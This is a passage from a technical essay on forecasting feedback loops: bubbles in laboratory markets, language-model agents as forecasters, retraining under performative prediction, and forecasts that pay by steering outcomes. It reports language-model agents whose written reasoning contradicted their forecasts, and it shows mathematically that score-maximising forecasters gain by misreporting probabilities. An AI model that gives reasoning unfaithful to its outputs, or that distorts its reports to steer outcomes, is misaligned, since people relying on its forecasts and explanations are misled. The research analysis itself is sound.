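The six markets at 0.71 took between 27 and 42 periods to converge. One market at 0.95 had a bubble that peaked at about 800, over 13 times the fixed point, which accounts for much of the 87%. With so few markets, the difference between 0.95 and 0.86 was not statistically significant, but the markets at 0.71 were significantly closer to 60 than those in either of the other groups.

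Bubbles could grow this large partly because participants had to forecast two periods beyond the last known price. Their forecasts of the next period's price determined the current price, so they had to make them before they knew the current price. This timing doesn't change the equation for x(t). Heemeijer and colleagues had removed the extra period from their positive-feedback markets to make them comparable with the cobweb markets.

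The individual forecasts only partly fit the trend-following calculation. Among participants with a statistically significant trend coefficient, the median g at b = 0.95 was 1.28, which makes bg 1.22 and implies growing swings, as observed. At b = 0.86 the median was only 0.52, which implies fast convergence, but none of these markets converged. At b = 0.71 the median was 1.38, which makes bg 0.99 and implies that swings would barely shrink, but all of these markets converged. A single fixed rule is evidently too simple, and at b = 0.86 only about half the participants had a significant coefficient. When Bao and Hommes fitted the switching model instead, the share of the strong trend rule fell with the slope, from 40% at b = 0.95 to 31% at 0.86 and 25% at 0.71.

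Bao and Hommes suggest that a positive-feedback market converges only if its slope is about 0.7 or less. Their data are consistent with a boundary anywhere between 0.71 and 0.86. The markets also differed in size, with six forecasters at 0.95 and ten at the lower slopes. The later version of their paper, *When speculators meet suppliers* (2019), concludes more cautiously that policies which add negative feedback may stabilise speculative bubbles.

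Hennequin and colleagues looked for the boundary in markets with two goods, where each price depends on the forecasts of both. Such a market has four slopes, and its leading *eigenvalue* takes the place of b. If forecasters are naive, the most persistent error is multiplied by this eigenvalue each period. After the first ten periods, prices were on average 5% away from the fixed point when the eigenvalue was 0.7 and 219% away when it was 0.95. At 1.1, where learning theory also predicts instability, some groups drove both prices to the maximum of 100, some drove them to zero, and in others prices swung back and forth.

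They also tried a market with complex eigenvalues of size 0.95, in which the two prices don't rise and fall together. The average distance was only 14%, although naive forecasts would converge just as slowly as in the unstable market with the same eigenvalue size. The researchers' explanation is that forecasters who look at both prices often see one rising and the other falling, so they extrapolate trends less. In a version of the switching model that they calibrated to these experiments, the boundary for ordinary positive feedback is about 0.85.

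Experimenters have weakened positive feedback in other ways. Hommes describes asset markets in which computerised traders always expected a price of 60 and gained influence as the price moved away from it. In some of these markets the price converged slowly, and in others it swung around 60. In a market without such traders, the price rose to a cap of 1000 and then crashed.

Evans, Hommes and colleagues (2022), in *Are long-horizon expectations (de-)stabilizing?*, varied how far ahead people forecast. In their model, the longer the period over which people forecast the average price, the less their forecasts affect the current price. Prices often strayed from the fixed point for a long time when everyone forecast one period ahead, but converged to it when everyone forecast ten periods ahead. Even a modest share of long-range forecasters was enough for prices to converge. The weaker feedback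 may not be the only reason, because long-range forecasters also disagreed more and so were less likely to follow the same trend.

### Language models as forecasters

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the experiment with opposite slopes, replacing the six people in each market with copies of a language model. They queried OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and April 2024. The agents received nearly the same instructions as the human participants and had to give their reasoning before each forecast.

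Under negative feedback, people typically converged within ten periods, GPT-4 agents in 10 to 15, and GPT-3.5 agents in about 25. Under positive feedback, GPT-3.5 agents did not converge and produced large swings that were slower than the human ones. GPT-4 agents soon settled on a steady price slightly above 60, as one human group had.

Both models' trend coefficients were close to zero under negative feedback and clearly positive under positive feedback. Under positive feedback, GPT-4's coefficients were similar to the human average of 0.67, and GPT-3.5's were higher. The agents varied less than people did.

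These results depended on how many of its earlier answers, with their reasoning, an agent could see, which is called its *memory*. All agents saw the full history of prices and of their own forecasts, but GPT-4 agents with a memory of one answer did not converge in either market, while those with a memory of three or more converged in both. *Temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, mattered less.

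The agents' written reasons did not always match their forecasts. In one GPT-3.5 market, a long price rise ended when an agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it wrote that the price would keep rising. The researchers attribute the lower forecast to randomness in the model's answers.

Both models are now far out of date. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 mostly newer models in a positive-feedback market with a slope of 1/1.05, where participants again had to forecast two periods ahead. In each market, six copies of the same model forecast for 50 periods. They defined a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. They ran no negative-feedback markets, so their results show how newer models handle strong positive feedback but not whether those models behave differently when feedback is negative.

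OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and the small open model OLMO-Think produced bubbles in every run, and Qwen3-32B did in 40% of runs. Human groups had produced bubbles in five of six markets. Seven models formed no bubbles but made systematically biased forecasts. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at or very near 60.

More capable models are therefore not always more stable. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when forecasters are capable enough to extrapolate a trend but not capable enough to work out the fixed point. Qwen3-14B's bubbles disappeared when they switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

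The fixed point was also easier to find here than in the experiment with opposite slopes, because the instructions gave the asset's dividend, 3, and the interest rate, 5%, and dividing the first by the second gives 60. Some models may also have recognised the experiment. When asked directly, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could identify it and its main result. But o3 still produced bubbles, so being able to identify the experiment did not guarantee a stable market.

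Models that kept a market stable when grouped with copies of themselves did not always stabilise a mixed market. Saxena and colleagues ran a market with the same six different models 50 times. Only two of the models had formed bubbles when grouped with their own copies. Outcomes in the mixed market varied widely, with bubbles in about half of the runs, sometimes after 25 calm periods.

*Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) also finds that language models extrapolate. They expect recent trends in individual stock returns to continue, although these returns tend to reverse, and changing the prompt does not easily correct this. In *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025), language-model agents formed expectations in a game with network effects, another kind of positive feedback. When past prices had fluctuated without a clear trend,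 stronger network effects made the agents disagree more and moved their expectations further from equilibrium.

A model that can find the fixed point may have good reason to stop forecasting it. Saxena and colleagues placed one Gemini-3-Flash agent in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. It first forecast the fixed point, 60, then switched to predicting the other agents' forecasts after detecting that they were following a trend. It earned 536 points per period on average, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents. A GPT-5 Mini agent in the same position also switched to trend-following, but more cautiously, and earned 320. Compared with markets of six Qwen agents, bubbles formed more slowly with GPT-5 Mini and slightly faster with Gemini-3-Flash. The bubbles with Gemini-3-Flash also burst sooner, with prices falling to half their peak in 5.9 periods on average instead of 8.6.

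## Credit-scoring and watch-time models retrained on data they shape

People in laboratory markets can change how they forecast when a rule stops working, but most machine learning models follow a fixed procedure. A bank that predicts loan defaults fits a model to past borrowers, uses it for some months, and then fits a new one to more recent data. Engineers usually see this retraining as a way to keep up with a changing world. If the old model influenced the recent data, the bank is also doing what the naive hog farmers did, forecasting from outcomes that its earlier forecasts helped produce. Its forecast is more complicated than a price, because the model has many parameters and can affect both whether borrowers default and what they put on their applications.

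### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which this process settles. Let θ be the model's parameters, such as the weights on income and existing debts in a credit score. Once the bank deploys θ, it observes data from a distribution D(θ). The bank then finds the parameters with the lowest average *loss* (a penalty for prediction errors) on those data and deploys them.

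Their main theorem uses three quantities:

- *Sensitivity* (ε) is the most that the data can shift when the parameters move by one unit. The shift is the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- *Smoothness* (β) is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or a data point move by one unit.
- *Strong convexity* (γ) is the least curvature the loss can have. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl without flat stretches, so it has a single lowest point.

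If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges from any starting point to a unique performatively stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. Cutting the distance by a factor of 100 takes at most seven rounds if this ratio is 0.5, but can take 90 if it is 0.95.

The proof compares two deployed models whose parameters are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so at any given point the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βεd. The best parameters for the first data set minimize its average loss, so the slope there is zero. On the second data set, the slope at that same point is at most βεd. Because each average loss has curvature at least γ, its slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from its minimum, so the second minimum is at most βεd/γ away from the first. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two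 models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a stable model exists and that repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model.

The cobweb condition is a special case of the theorem's condition. Suppose the model is a single number p, the loss is the squared error (p − y)², and the average outcome is a + bp. The slope of the loss is 2(p − y), so β and γ are both 2 and cancel. The best forecast for the last round's data is their average, so retraining replaces p with a + bp. If a change in the forecast shifts all outcomes equally, ε is the size of b, and the theorem requires b to be between −1 and 1.

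### Size without sign

Because ε is a distance, it is never negative, so the theorem treats b = −1.5 and b = 1.5 alike. Yet hog farmers facing a slope of −1.5 can reach the fixed point by repeatedly moving their forecast halfway to the last price, whereas no partial step helps at 1.5. The theorem's condition cannot be relaxed if it must cover every possible response of a given strength. Perdomo and colleagues show this with the outcome 1 + εp, for which retraining fails whenever ε is 1 or more.

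Ignoring signs can also make a condition too strict when several models interact. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies firms that retrain at the same time on data they all influence. A matrix records how strongly each firm's model can move each firm's next model. Retraining converges if the matrix's *spectral radius*, its long-run growth factor under repeated multiplication, is below 1. This improves on an earlier condition that combined all the influences into one number. If nine firms form a ring and each influences only the next, with a strength of 0.5, that number is 1.5 but the spectral radius is 0.5.

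The entries of this matrix are still sizes, so they omit the signs of the influences. Suppose two firms' next models both equal 0.6 times the first firm's current model minus 0.6 times the second's. The matrix of sizes has a spectral radius of 1.2, so the theorem doesn't apply. But the two models are equal after one round, so the influences cancel in the next round and both models reach the fixed point.

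### Examples in which retraining never settles

If the loss isn't strongly convex, retraining can fail to converge however weak the feedback is. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ, where ε is a positive number that sets the strength of the feedback. If the deployed θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying θ = −1 makes y negative, so the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, even if ε is tiny, because the loss is a straight line in θ and its lowest point is always at one end of the range.

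Retraining can also fail when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. Suppose the forecast p lies between 0 and 1, the loss is squared error, and the outcome is 0 if p is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Starting from 1, retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0, with the largest possible error each time. No finite ε describes this response, and no forecast is stable. The same is true of the traffic app whose users all avoid a road at the same threshold.

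Outcomes often jump at a cutoff when people act on it. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin data, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

A forecaster can restore a kind of stability by retraining on the data from all past rounds, not just the last, and finally choosing at random among all the models it has deployed. In the example above, the forecasts become running averages of the outcomes: 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on toward 1/2. In the long run, no single forecast would have done noticeably better on the outcomes these forecasts produced.

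This works for any response, however strong or abrupt, if the loss is strongly convex and its slope is bounded. But the guarantee applies to the mixture of models, not to any single model. Outcomes in the example keep alternating between 0 and 1, and a forecaster who settled on exactly 1/2 would see only outcomes of 0.

### A simulated credit market

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that predicts defaults with logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. They used data on ten features of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had.

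After each deployment, every applicant shifted these features by −ε times the model's weights to look less risky. A larger ε meant the features were easier to change. The shifts did not affect who defaulted.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. In a version with only two features, both changeable, the parameters oscillated at a large ε, as forecasts do under strong negative feedback. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. None met the stricter condition for gradient descent, which takes a small step to reduce the current loss instead of fully minimizing it. Gradient descent still converged for small ε, though more slowly, so a model that fails these conditions may still be stable.

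The borrowers' records were real, but the researchers chose how applicants would react, so the simulation tests the theorem and not how people respond to credit scores. It also omits a positive feedback loop that they describe elsewhere in the paper, in which the bank charges a risky-looking borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Fybish and Susnjak describe another omitted loop, in which a real bank sees repayment records only for the loans it approved.

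### Watch time and the stable signal

Hardt asks what happens when a model's influence is too strong for the theorem. His main example is again a video platform that promotes what it expects people to watch, but here it predicts watch times. If p is the prediction for a video, its average watch time is

q = s + bp

where s, the part that the model doesn't affect, is the *stable signal*. The platform chooses its next prediction p′ by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large predictions:

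(p′ − q)² + δp′²

Engineers call such a penalty *regularisation* and normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it also controls feedback. Setting the slope 2(p′ − q) + 2δp′ to zero gives p′ = q/(1 + δ), and therefore

p′ = (s + bp)/(1 + δ)

The fixed point is s/(1 + δ − b), and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by b/(1 + δ). Retraining converges if |b| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty δ can stabilise feedback of any strength b.

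Prominent videos also appear more often in the training data, which would count towards ε in the earlier theorem. This has no effect in Hardt's model because the platform can fit each video's prediction separately, as long as every video keeps some viewers.

### A stable point can be perverse

The table shows where the fixed point lies for different penalties when b = 1.5 and two videos have stable signals of 4 minutes and 2 minutes.

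| Penalty δ | Multiplier per round | Predictions at the fixed point (minutes) | Resulting watch times (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −8 and −4 | −8 and −4 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 8 and 4 | 16 and 8 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1.6 and 0.8 | 6.4 and 3.2 |

Without a penalty, the fixed point is s/(1 − 1.5), or −2 times the signal. It satisfies the definition of performative stability, but it gives the better video an impossible watch time of −8 minutes and ranks the worse video first. Retraining also moves the predictions away from it. Starting from 0, the predictions for the better video are 4, 10, 19 and 32.5 minutes, and they keep growing until the linear relationship stops being realistic.

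The problem also arises with click probabilities, so it isn't only that watch times can't be negative. Hardt shows that the same equations describe retraining on click probabilities if s, p and q are *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a click to the chance of no click. Suppose s = 1 for a good clip, which means that 73% of visitors would click if the platform predicted 50%. With b = 1.5, the clip's fixed point has log-odds of −2, or a 12% chance of a click. If the platform predicts 12%, it hides the clip, and 12% of visitors click. A clip with half the signal (s = 0.5) has a fixed point of 27%. Both forecasts are valid probabilities and accurate, but they rank the better clip below the weaker one.

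With a large enough penalty, retraining ranks the two videos correctly. Hardt concludes that retraining finds the stable signal even if, say, clicks depend 90% on how the platform ranks items and only 10% on their quality. He acknowledges that this holds for the ranking but not for the absolute numbers. In the table, actual watch times are 1 + δ times the predictions. The penalty also changes how long visitors watch the better video, from 16 minutes when δ = 1 to 6.4 minutes when δ = 3.

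If the platform knows b, it can convert the penalised predictions into the unpenalised fixed point by multiplying them by (1 + δ − b)/(1 − b). This is useful when b is below 1, but at b = 1.5 it only gives the unpenalised fixed point of −8 and −4.

Even the ranking is reliable only if prominence affects all videos equally. Hardt allows b to differ between videos, so each video can have a different fixed point, s/(1 + δ − b). With δ = 1, a video with s = 4 and b = 0 gets a prediction of 2, while one with s = 2 and b = 1.5 gets 4. Retraining therefore converges to predictions that rank the worse video first.

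### Estimating b from past retraining

The platform doesn't need to know b in advance. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are three successive predictions, subtracting one update from the next removes the signal:

p₂ − p₁ = [b/(1 + δ)](p₁ − p₀)

Multiplying the ratio of the two changes by 1 + δ therefore gives b. For a model with many predictions, Hardt estimates the ratio by regressing the second set of changes on the first.

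The method works even if retraining diverges. The navigation service described earlier used no penalty and published travel times of 35, 24 and 37.2 minutes. These changed by −11 and then 13.2 minutes, so b is 13.2/(−11) = −1.2. The stable part is 24 + 1.2 × 35 = 66, and the fixed point is 66/2.2 = 30. The service could therefore have published the correct forecast of 30 minutes after two retrainings.

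But the calculation assumes that nothing else changed. Suppose watch times rise by 2 minutes a month for seasonal reasons and the model has no influence on them. Successive predictions of 10, 12 and 14 minutes still give a ratio of 1, which looks like strong positive feedback. Hardt confirms that when the signal or the feedback varies over time, the ratio doesn't identify b without further assumptions.

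Sampling error is another difficulty, especially near the stable model, where the changes are small. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) addresses it by estimating how strong the feedback is near that model, since this is generally unknown in applications. In simulations with strong feedback, confidence intervals that left out part of the feedback's effect missed the stable model much too often. With mild feedback, including that part made little difference.

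In practice, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), developers stop retraining once the updates fall below a chosen threshold. But a model whose updates are small can still be far from its fixed point, as in the laboratory markets with slopes near 1. If b is 0.99 and there is no penalty, a forecast that has just moved by 0.1 is still about 10 from the fixed point.

### Remedies that depend on the sign

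Gradient descent shows most clearly why the sign of the feedback matters as well as its size. For very small steps, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee requires ε to be below γ/(β + γ), which is 1/2 for the squared loss. This is stricter than their condition for full retraining, and they asked whether the gap was real. It isn't in the single-number case, where a gradient step is the same as a partial update under adaptive expectations. That update converges for any b below 1, however negative, if the step is small enough.

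Hardt proves a more general version for the squared loss, with a penalty and random data. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the data vary enough in every direction, the parameters converge for any b below 1 + δ, however negative.

Small steps are the better remedy for strong negative feedback, because a penalty distorts the forecast. Suppose s = 10 and b = −4, which makes the accurate forecast 2. Full retraining converges only if the penalty δ is above 3. With δ = 4, it settles on a forecast of about 1.1, but the outcome is about 5.6. Small steps reach 2 without a penalty. If b is above 1, however, small steps converge only if a penalty makes 1 + δ greater than b.

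Updating a model in small steps can require many releases. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) compares releasing a new model after every gradient step with releasing one only after many steps. The second approach can reach the same accuracy with far fewer releases, but it approximates full retraining, so it can overshoot under strong negative feedback.

A platform that needs only a ranking can instead use *normalisation*, rescaling all its predictions by a common factor after each round so that their overall size is 1. Hardt proves that the ranking then approaches that of the stable signal for any positive b, unless the initial predictions are exactly opposite to the signal. If the signal has strength α, each round multiplies the error by at most b/(α + b), where the error is the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal. In the example with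 90% ranking and 10% quality, this factor is 0.9, so 22 rounds cut the error to a tenth.

The theorem does not cover negative b, and normalisation can fail in that case. If α = 1, b = −2 and the predictions already match the signal, the outcomes are 1 − 2 = −1 times the signal, so the next model ranks everything in reverse. That model's predictions lead to outcomes of 1 + 2 = 3 times the signal, so the model after it restores the original ranking. Rescaling limits the size of the predictions but does not stop their sign from changing.

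Mixing in data that the model doesn't affect helps retraining converge under both positive and negative feedback. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) shows that if a share w of the data is independent of the model, the ratio in the convergence theorem shrinks by a factor of 1 − w. With b = −1.5 and w = 0.4, the effective slope is −0.9, and full retraining converges. However, the independent data may itself change over time, so that the model has to keep adjusting.

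### Strong feedback with many parameters

With many parameters, a stable model may exist but be impractical to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding one is *PPAD-hard* once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1. That means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result holds even for a squared loss and a linear response, but the hard cases confine the parameters to a limited range. Without such limits, a linear response leaves only a system of linear equations to solve, so the result doesn't contradict Hardt's shortcut.

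Anagnostides and colleagues warn against simply adding regularisation until the ratio falls below 1, because this may eliminate the meaningful stable models. Hardt's penalty avoids this problem only under his assumptions about how outcomes respond.

The ratio in this hardness result again does not distinguish positive from negative feedback, but the hard cases must include positive feedback in at least some direction. If the loss is squared and any change in the model moves the data's average in an opposing direction, a standard argument shows that small enough steps lead to a unique stable model, however strong the response.

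Developers who don't need a single stable model can use a mixture of models instead. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number of deployments needed to find a stable mixture to roughly d × log(1/error) for models with d parameters, with no restriction on how the data respond to the deployed model. This helps a platform that collects plenty of data but can release only a few dozen models a year. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. Ordinary retraining can fail when εβ/γ is exactly 1.

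Using older data can also help ordinary retraining. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the last round alone, and can converge faster than any method using only the last round can guarantee.

### Language models trained on model-written text

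However, keeping old data can be a disadvantage under positive feedback. Hardt considers a language model trained on text written partly by people and partly by the previous model. If the previous model supplies a share b of the text, each round multiplies the new model's distance from human text by b. This is positive feedback with a slope below 1, so the model converges to human text whenever people supply a fixed share, however small. With 90% model-written text, 22 rounds cut the initial distance to a tenth.

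If developers instead keep all the old text and add the same mixture every round, the error after t rounds is proportional to t^(b − 1), the same slow rate as for farmers who average all past prices. With b = 0.9, reducing the error tenfold takes roughly ten billion rounds.

Both calculations assume unlimited text in each round. With no human text, b is 1 and the formula implies that the model never changes. But with finite samples, each round adds random errors that no outside data corrects, and rare expressions can disappear.

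## A coin whose odds depend on the forecast

When retraining converges, the final forecast is accurate, but an inaccurate one may score better, as with the video clip in the first section. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast, an example simple enough to solve exactly.

Their version has two kinds of coin, one biased toward heads and the other equally biased toward tails. The two cases mirror each other, so it is enough to follow the first. Let x be the forecast minus 1/2, and let y be the resulting chance of heads minus 1/2. Then

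y = μ + bx

where μ is the coin's bias when the forecast is 50%, and b is the slope as before. With μ = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a forecast of 50% gives a 60% chance of heads, and a forecast of 70% gives 66%.

The chance of heads must stay between 0 and 1 for every possible forecast, so the absolute value of b can be at most 1 − 2μ. With μ = 0.1, b must lie between −0.8 and 0.8. Full retraining therefore converges for every such coin.

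### The stable forecast and the optimal forecast

A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes it produced. Once those outcomes are fixed, the best Brier score goes to the forecast that equals the actual chance of heads. Stability therefore requires x = μ + bx, which gives

stable forecast: x = μ/(1 − b)

This forecast is the fixed point, or the honest report. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

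A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when the outcomes are allowed to respond to it. The expected Brier score is the squared error plus the unpredictability of the coin:

(x − y)² + 1/4 − y² = 1/4 − 2μx + (1 − 2b)x²

If b is below 1/2, this is a bowl-shaped curve. Its lowest point, as long as it lies within the range of possible forecasts, is

optimal forecast: x = μ/(1 − 2b)

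The two formulas agree only when b is zero. With μ = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the stable forecast is 0.643 and the optimal forecast is 0.75. Publishing 0.75 raises the chance of heads to 0.675. The forecast is then 7.5 percentage points too high, but its expected score improves from 0.2296 to 0.2250.

The data that the honest forecast produces don't show this improvement. In those data, heads comes up 64.3% of the time, and a forecast of 0.75 would have scored 0.241, worse than the honest one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the change in score from a new model into *learning*, the change on existing data, and *steering*, the further change that occurs because the new model shifts the data. Here learning makes the score 0.0115 worse and steering makes it 0.0161 better. They compare stable models to echo chambers because the data such a model generates never contradict it.

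### Overstating and understating

Perdomo and colleagues do not work out how the sign of b affects the optimal forecast, so the comparison in this part is a new calculation from their formulas. Subtracting the optimal forecast's expected score from the stable forecast's gives the gain from steering:

gain = μ²b² / [(1 − 2b)(1 − b)²]

The table shows the results for μ = 0.1. When b is at least 0.4, the formula for the optimal forecast gives a probability of 1 or more, so the best report is 1.

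| Slope b | Honest report | Best-scoring report | Chance of heads after best-scoring report | Gain in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.569 | 0.0008 |
| −0.3 | 0.577 | 0.5625 | 0.581 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.0046 |
| 0.4 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.0222 |
| 0.6 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.0875 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The optimal forecast overstates the chance of heads under positive feedback and understates it under negative feedback. As long as the optimal forecast is below 1, its error (the forecast minus the actual chance of heads) is exactly bx, which has the same sign as b.

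In both cases, however, steering moves the chance of heads further from 1/2 than an honest report would. It multiplies the distance from 1/2 by 1 + b²/(1 − 2b), which is above 1 for either sign of b. A steering forecaster wants the coin to be more predictable, which here means more likely to land heads, so the forecaster exaggerates the chance of heads if a high forecast produces more heads and understates it if a high forecast produces fewer.

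A forecaster gains less by steering when feedback is negative. With b = 0.3, raising the forecast 10 points above the honest report raises the chance of heads by 3 points, leaving an error of 7 points. With b = −0.3, the forecaster has to lower the forecast by 10 points to get the same 3-point rise, and the error is 13 points. The chance of heads under an honest report is also closer to 1/2 when b is negative, and near 1/2 a small change in the odds barely affects how predictable the coin is. The gain at b = 0.3 is therefore about 14 times the gain at b = −0.3. When b is close to zero, its sign makes little difference, and the gain is close to μ²b² either way.

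The contrast is even larger if μ can vary too. For a straight-line response with negative b, no combination of μ and b gives a gain above about 0.004. With positive b, the gain can be as large as b²/4, which is 0.16 at b = 0.8.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) independently derives the positive-feedback half of this pattern. In Chan's "drift" model, the chance of an event moves part of the way toward the forecast. The report with the best expected Brier score is then too high when the true chance is above 1/2 and too low when it is below. If experts face no fines for misreporting, Chan's formula is the same as the one for the coin.

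Chan also simulated a form of negative feedback called "reversion", in which extreme forecasts make the outcome less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory seems assured. The pattern reversed, as expected from the coin example. Suppose the candidate would have an 80% chance of winning if the forecast were 50%. In Chan's model, the honest forecast is about 73%, but the best-scoring one is about 68%, which gives the candidate a 76% chance of winning.

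### When certainty scores best

The optimal forecast rises with b and reaches certainty when b = 1/2 − μ. At that value and above, the forecaster does best by announcing that heads is certain, even though it usually isn't. Perdomo and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that b is below 1/2 − μ. The video clip, with μ = 0.15 and b = 0.5, is one of the excluded cases.

When a coin is slightly biased, the optimal forecast moves abruptly to certainty as b approaches 1/2. With μ = 0.01, it is 0.60 at b = 0.45 and 1 at b = 0.49. With a fair coin (μ = 0), it is 1/2 for every b below 1/2 and either 0 or 1 for every b above 1/2.

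The fair coin also shows that a stable forecast can score worse than every other forecast. If b = 0.6, retraining converges to the accurate forecast of 1/2, which scores 0.25, while a forecast of 1 scores 0.20. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) uses a problem of the same form to prove that a unique stable model can have the worst possible score, even when feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge to it.

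More generally, they found that the score as a function of the model is guaranteed to be bowl-shaped when the ratio εβ/γ from the previous section is at most 1/2, under an extra condition on how the data respond. Retraining is guaranteed to converge when the ratio is below 1. When the ratio is between 1/2 and 1, retraining can therefore converge even though the score has peaks and valleys that make the optimal model hard to find. For the coin, the ratio is the size of b.

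As with retraining, a threshold based only on the size of the feedback is stricter than necessary when the feedback is negative. The coin's score curves upward whenever 1 − 2b is positive, which includes every negative b, so negative feedback never gives the predictor an incentive to jump to certainty.

When b is positive, the gain can shrink as b grows. With μ = 0.1, it peaks at about 0.094 near b = 0.66 and then falls to zero at b = 0.8, where the honest forecast is 1. Strong positive feedback makes the outcome very predictable even under an honest forecast, so the forecaster gains less by distorting the forecast.

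### The same test with the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but a higher score is better rather than worse. It is close to the objective used to train language models, so it matters whether the sign result also holds for this score.

Oesterheld and colleagues derive a condition that any optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy if the scoring rule and the response are smooth. For a yes-or-no event it becomes

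p − f(p) = b × G′(p)/G″(p)

Here G(p) is the average score of an honest forecast of p, where higher is better, and b is the slope at p. G″ is positive for both scores. G is lowest at p = 1/2, because an even chance is the hardest to predict, so G′ is positive above 1/2 and negative below. When the forecast is above 1/2, the error p − f(p) therefore has the same sign as b under either score.

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is b(p − 1/2), which is the error found for the coin. For the logarithmic score it is

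b × p(1 − p) × ln[p/(1 − p)]

Solving this numerically for μ = 0.1 gives an optimal report of about 0.726 at b = 0.3 and 0.563 at b = −0.3. The honest reports are still 0.643 and 0.577, so the forecaster again overstates at b = 0.3 and understates at b = −0.3. Chan found the same directions of misreporting in simulations with the logarithmic score and a third rule, the spherical score.

The logarithmic score prevents false certainty, because a forecaster who says 1 and is wrong scores minus infinity. At b = 0.6, the forecaster still exaggerates, but less than under the Brier score. The best report is about 0.95 instead of 1, and with a report of 0.95, heads comes up 87% of the time.

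The turning point is at 1/2 because the scoring rule treats the two outcomes alike. Under a rule that doesn't, G may be lowest at another probability, and a forecaster may gain by making a particular outcome more likely even when this makes the event harder to predict.

### Predictability as the source of the gain

Steering pays in the coin example because the forecast can change how predictable the outcome is. Suppose instead that the forecaster predicts a number, and that publishing p produces f(p) plus random noise with a fixed variance σ². The expected squared error is

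(p − f(p))² + σ²

The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is zero at any fixed point. So an accurate forecast is optimal whatever the sign or size of b. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the outcome averages b times the forecast and has a variance of 1. Full retraining diverges if b is above 1 or below −1, but the fixed point remains optimal.

The hog market with b = −1.5 is of this kind if random variation in the price is equally large whatever the forecast. Naive forecasts move further from $100 each time, but a forecaster scored by squared error has no reason to publish any forecast other than $100.

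Steering can reduce a forecaster's expected error even when the slope is zero. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, the forecast doesn't affect the average outcome, but the outcome's standard deviation is proportional to the forecast. Suppose the average is 10 and the standard deviation is half the forecast. An accurate forecast of 10 has an expected squared error of 25. A forecast of 8 is too low by 2, which adds 4 to the expected squared error, but the variance falls to 16, so the total is 20.

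For a yes-or-no event, the chance q also determines the variance, q(1 − q). Moving the chance therefore changes the variance too, except at exactly 1/2, where a small move has almost no effect. As a result, the incentive to steer can depend on which question the forecaster is asked. Miller and colleagues describe an election in which predicting a large margin discourages people from voting, with noise that does not depend on the forecast. A forecaster who can publish any margin and is scored by squared error has no reason to steer, but could gain by distorting the forecast if scored instead on the probability that a candidate wins.

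The constant-noise result also assumes that the forecaster can publish an accurate forecast for every case. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that machine learning models are often too limited for this, which makes stable models differ from optimal ones. Suppose a platform has to publish one watch time p for two videos. People watch the first for 4 + 0.5p minutes and the second for 2 minutes. Retraining settles on 4, which produces watch times of 6 and 2 and an average squared error of 4. Publishing 3.2 produces watch times of 5.6 and 2 and an error of 3.6. The lower forecast brings the two watch times closer together, so a single number fits them better.

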